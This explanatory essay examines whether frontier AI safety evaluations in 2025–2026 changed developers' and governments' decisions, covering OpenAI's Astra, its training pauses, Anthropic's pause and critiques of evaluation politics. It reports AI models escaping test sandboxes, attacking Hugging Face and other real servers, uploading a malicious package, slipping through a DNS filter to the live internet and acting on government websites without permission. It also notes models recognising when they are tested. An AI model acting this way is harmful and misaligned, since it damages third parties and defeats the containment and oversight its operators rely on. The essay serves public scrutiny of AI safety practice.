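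Companies resist this even when a parliament asks. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment. A week later, White (2026) replied for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, because they could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

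## Did evaluations change what developers and governments did?

Supporters of evaluations expected tests to show that a model was becoming dangerous before it harmed anyone, and developers or governments to act on the warning. Companies promised to act in their safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among the policies' shared features, a commitment to halt development if a worrying ability appears before the developer has suitable safeguards.

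Tests have sometimes given early warning. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that the success rate of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag hacking exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. OpenAI said future models might be able to help with sophisticated intrusions, and it put more money into tools for defenders. About nine months later, it had a model that might be able to attack well-protected systems on its own.

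Despite the warning, OpenAI did not secure its own tests well enough. In July 2026, models in one of its cyber evaluations escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes reassuring results less reliable.

### Cases in which a test may have changed something

It is usually easy to find out that someone tested a model and much harder to find out whether the result mattered. Developers change models before release for many reasons, and rarely explain what they would have done if a test had gone differently. These are the best-documented cases:

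| Model and date | Who tested it | Who decided | What changed | Evidence that the test mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic | It released the model with ASL-3 safeguards | Strong, because a published rule tied the safeguards to the tests |
| OpenAI's models, June 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | It strengthened its biological safeguards and security | Moderate, and from OpenAI's own account |
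| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI and AISI | OpenAI | It fixed two security flaws and improved its safeguards | Fairly strong for the two flaws |
| Gemini | FAR.AI | Google | It made the model less willing to promote violence | Moderate, and second-hand |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Not public | The American government | It restricted access for two to three weeks | Weak, because the government published no test results |
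| Astra, August and September 2026 | OpenAI and expert testers | OpenAI | It slowed development and limited access to the strongest cyber features | Strong, though outsiders cannot check most of the results |
| Anthropic's next models, November 2026 | Anthropic, with a review by METR | Anthropic | It stopped the general release of new advanced models | Weak, because Anthropic gave only a general reason |

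OpenAI's handling of Astra, the model that became GPT-6 Astra, came closest to what supporters of evaluations had hoped for. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that after internal tests it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

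Further tests confirmed the suspicion. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* describes two that expert testers ran on specially hardened software. In one, Astra took control of a computer after the computer's browser opened a single web file. In the other, it combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached the critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still planned to release Astra widely, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features.

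There is therefore good evidence that OpenAI acted on a test result. The length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI had not announced a release date. Less than four weeks after the first warning, it was already saying that the model would come out "soon". The company also made all the important decisions itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of its leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

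### Has an outside test ever delayed a release?

Critics often say that no outside evaluation has ever stopped or delayed a release. One critic, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, wrote on LessWrong that, as far as they knew, no such evaluation had ever forced a company to do anything.

The Astra case disproves the claim that evaluations never changed what developers did, but the public record mostly supports that claim for tests by outsiders. ARC's test of GPT-4 in 2023 probably had little effect on the model's release, and the American and British institutes made no recommendation about releasing Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1 in 2024. When METR disagreed with Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, Anthropic did not have to delay anything.

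There are two possible exceptions. In June 2026 the American government limited who could use Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. A government test may have led to those limits, but officials have not said so. Anthropic's pause in late November came soon after METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR's work could have influenced the decision, although Anthropic had also concluded on its own that it had crossed its threshold for automated research.

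We also expect the public record to miss some cases. An evaluator under a confidentiality agreement might persuade a company to delay a release by a week, and neither would have much reason to announce it.

Outside evaluators have had a clearer effect on safeguards than on release dates. brainai-pro.pages.dev's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a second-hand summary of a statement by OpenAI, describes repeated rounds in which CAISI and AISI attacked a safeguard, OpenAI strengthened it, and the evaluators tried again. The work led to fixes in products that many people were already using. But a company has good commercial reasons to accept free help with its security, so these fixes do not show that it would accept advice to hold back a product.

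### Did tests or incidents cause OpenAI's pauses?

OpenAI restricted its own research several times between July and September 2026. The restrictions covered different work and had different causes, though news reports often merged them into two "pauses".

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or slowed | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | Failures that staff saw while using it |
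| July, right after the Hugging Face attack | Research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools with internet access | An incident during a cyber test |
| From 7 August | Parts of the work on Astra | Test results |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack and the results for Astra |
| September, announced on 25 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An incident during training |

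The July decision about the long-task model is evidence against relying on pre-release tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that limited use by staff revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. A model that works on a problem for a long time has more chances to do something its user does not want. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

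The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify because it happened during a test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full cyber abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and the test was not meant to measure whether they would escape, so what OpenAI learned from the attack was not a test result in the usual sense.

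OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both causes for the August pause. Some of the measures can be traced to one cause. The company restricted code execution immediately after the attack, before it had announced anything about Astra. On 7 August, after determining that Astra might have critical abilities, it began to require monitoring whenever the model used tools. OpenAI did not explain how much each cause contributed to the two-week halt in training.

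These measures required extra computing power and delayed training. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended, and OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August.

The September pause followed an incident during training and had little to do with test results. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent practising search tasks on a stored copy of the web reached a public chatbot. It did so through a gap in the filter for DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe enough, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

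The monitoring worked better than the filter. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the alarm reached human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI decided to abandon the affected training run and start a new one, although the old run had already penalised this kind of escape.

Other incidents added to the pressure. OpenAI announced the pause hours after admitting that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). One agent had found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without permission. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, but OpenAI did not confirm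 this. Transluce's finding added to the public case for caution that week, but nothing shows that it caused the pause.

By 24 October OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before that, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called for requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet make these documents as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power.

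Some internet users doubted OpenAI's explanations, 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. Some asked how outsiders could verify that the company had finished its security work in August, and others wondered whether the pause was marketing or an excuse for a disappointing training run. These suspicions are hard to rule out from outside. But marketing seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI described embarrassing failures in some detail and slowed down while investors were complaining that its revenue was growing too slowly.

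### Tests that caused incidents

Anthropic's safety tests also caused harm, as OpenAI's had. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cyber evaluations and found three in which its models had reached real systems, according to 北京商报. An outside partner was running the tests, and the network isolation was misconfigured. The models scanned internet addresses, entered real servers and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The two companies affected did not know until Anthropic told them.

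Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training. Meta disclosed a similar case, in which a model hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company misconfigured its internet access. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, also reports that American lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill at the time.

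These cases changed what developers did, though not in the way supporters of evaluations intended. Testers had removed safeguards to measure how dangerous the models could be, and the models then did some of the damage the tests were meant to help prevent. An evaluator that tests a strong model for hacking now needs better security than the simple sandboxes used in 2023.

Governments also seem to have responded more to incidents than to evaluation scores. After real attacks, Britain increased its institute's funding and the White House negotiated its accord. According to Condon, President Trump still told reporters in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

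The clearest example of evaluators directly influencing a government comes from Britain. In early August, AISI reported that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine cyber test. In November, after AISI's directors wrote a letter of warning, the prime minister proposed principles for an international agreement. He had not yet turned those principles into law, so the evaluators' influence on the government had not changed what companies had to do.

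### Leicht's critique of the politics of testing

Some critics think evaluations can make it harder to act on a danger. Leicht, writing around the time of o1, thought testing had won support largely because it looked neutral and cost companies little. That makes the support fragile, because a test that could block a valuable product would be expensive for them.

Leicht also pointed out that the same funders often pay both for evaluators and for the policy groups that want governments to require evaluations. Opponents can then portray the policy groups as lobbying for their friends' jobs. Leicht proposed that commercial evaluators with no political mission run the tests, while government institutes and other bodies decide which tests to order. The White House's complaints in September 2026 about evaluators' ties suggest that Leicht was right about the political weakness. Commercial testers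 have had trouble too, since one company's mistake led to Meta's incident.

The argument also holds that a story that a model *can* deceive its users gets almost as much attention if it happens in 1% of trials as in 50%, so evaluators have little to gain from carefully measuring how often a model misbehaves. Developers can benefit from such results too, because a frightening ability suggests an impressive product. They can give these results more prominence because they decide who gets access to their models and what goes in their safety documents.

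Astra provides some support for this. When OpenAI announced that the model was dangerously good at hacking, it was also trying to sell its models for defence against hackers. Fortune (2026) reports that the company saw these sales as a critical source of revenue. But an incentive to publicise a result does not make the result false, and OpenAI also gave most customers a weaker version of the model. Evaluators have also published unexciting results, such as METR's conclusion that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low.

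Leicht wanted evaluators to reduce the "rabbit-duck problem", in which worried people and sceptics read the same result in opposite ways, by emphasising more what models tend to do without encouragement. For misuse, Leicht wanted them to explain how much more harm an attacker could do with the model than without it. The Hugging Face attack was harder to dismiss than most test results because nobody had asked the models to attack the company, but sceptics could still point out that OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards.

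Leicht's most serious warning was that people get used to ignoring results. Leicht argued that evaluators should openly oppose a model's release if a test shows it is dangerous now, but that dramatic publicity is premature if the test shows only that later models might become dangerous. Leicht thought tests of the models of the time showed only this possible future danger, and feared that evaluators were damaging their credibility by publicizing the results so dramatically.

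Leicht proposed that each evaluation should lead to a recommendation, ranging from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". The evaluator, or a neutral body combining several results, should also say whether the concern was about the model being tested or about future ones. People could then check later whether a warning had been right. Evaluators now do only part of this. METR judges overall risk in its reviews, but it does not normally tell a company whether to release a model.

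The record partly supports this worry about inaction. Companies did act on test results for Claude Opus 4 and Astra, so they had not learned to ignore them. But OpenAI made some of its most expensive changes only after a real attack, although its scores had shown for months that its models were getting much better at hacking. It is hard to know whether the earlier results had too little effect because people had got used to them or because nobody had tested the weakness that caused the trouble.

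### The argument that developers should have to prove safety

An adviser to ControlAI made a more radical case on LessWrong, arguing that evaluations do harm and that funders should stop expanding them. The adviser recommended ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), as a better use of donors' money. The adviser therefore has an interest in where that money goes, as evaluators do.

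The argument begins with Apollo Research's account of how its work would reduce risk, which assumed that laws would require independent audits and action after a worrying result. The writer replied that no such laws existed, so evaluators depended on other people to pass them. Meanwhile, the writer argued, evaluators had taken up people and money that could have gone into campaigning for those laws.

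The second part is about the burden of proof. In 2023, leading experts warned that AI might cause human extinction, though they disagreed about how likely this was and how to prevent it. The writer concludes that a company should have to show that its research will not kill everyone before it continues. Evaluations reverse this burden, because a company can go ahead unless somebody else shows that a particular model is dangerous. Evaluators cannot provide proof of safety, since even AISI says that its tests do not establish that a system is safe.

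The writer also thought that evaluators were too close to the companies to challenge them, and that people took evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that the danger was not urgent.

Several readers replied that some relevant laws exist. The strongest example is the EU's Code of Practice. These laws have affected what companies publish. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, explains how the company's practices fit both the EU code and California's law. But companies still set their own limits under the EU code, and neither California nor New York bans dangerous releases. The writer was wrong that there were no rules, but largely right that no law lets an outside evaluator's finding stop a release.

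Another reply was that lawmakers need a working test before they can require one. A parliament could create a powerful agency and let it work out the details, but this takes more political support and might produce a slow bureaucracy that achieves little. If methods and trained evaluators already exist, a law only has to make companies cooperate with the evaluators.

The EU made evaluation compulsory in 2024 without waiting for good tests, and published detailed instructions a year later. But it could write those instructions fairly quickly because developers and evaluators had already produced policies to copy.

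One reader went further and said that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting laws passed. Their ideas certainly influenced the content, as the mention of self-copying in the White House's 2023 commitments suggests. It is much harder to show that a law would have failed without the evaluators. The ControlAI adviser's claim that evaluations took effort away from campaigning is equally hard to prove, because nobody knows what the people and donors involved would have done instead.

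The same reader pointed out that in countries such as the United States, the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict an activity, which stays legal until they persuade lawmakers. The reader compared AI to new medicines, which American manufacturers now have to prove safe and effective before selling. Congress introduced the safety requirement in 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed more than 100 people, and added effectiveness in 1962, after the thalidomide scandal. This comparison supports building up expertise early, but it also suggests that lawmakers may not use that expertise until after a disaster, and an AI disaster might be too large to learn from.

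Developers' own rules have shifted some of the burden of proof back to them. Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 added protections because they could not rule out a danger, without waiting for proof that it existed. OpenAI's call for safety cases would also put the burden on developers. So evaluations do not have to leave outsiders to prove that a model is dangerous. The company still decides how much doubt is acceptable, a power the ControlAI adviser wanted to take away.

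Evaluators also have the more modest defence that publishing a result informs people even if nobody has to act on it. Voters, journalists and politicians can use it to argue for a law, and customers can choose a safer product. Another reader objected that an honest report that a model cannot yet cause a catastrophe may make people complacent, and that they might later wish someone had pushed them to worry sooner. This could well happen, but if evaluators published only frightening results, people would soon stop trusting them and ignore their warnings.
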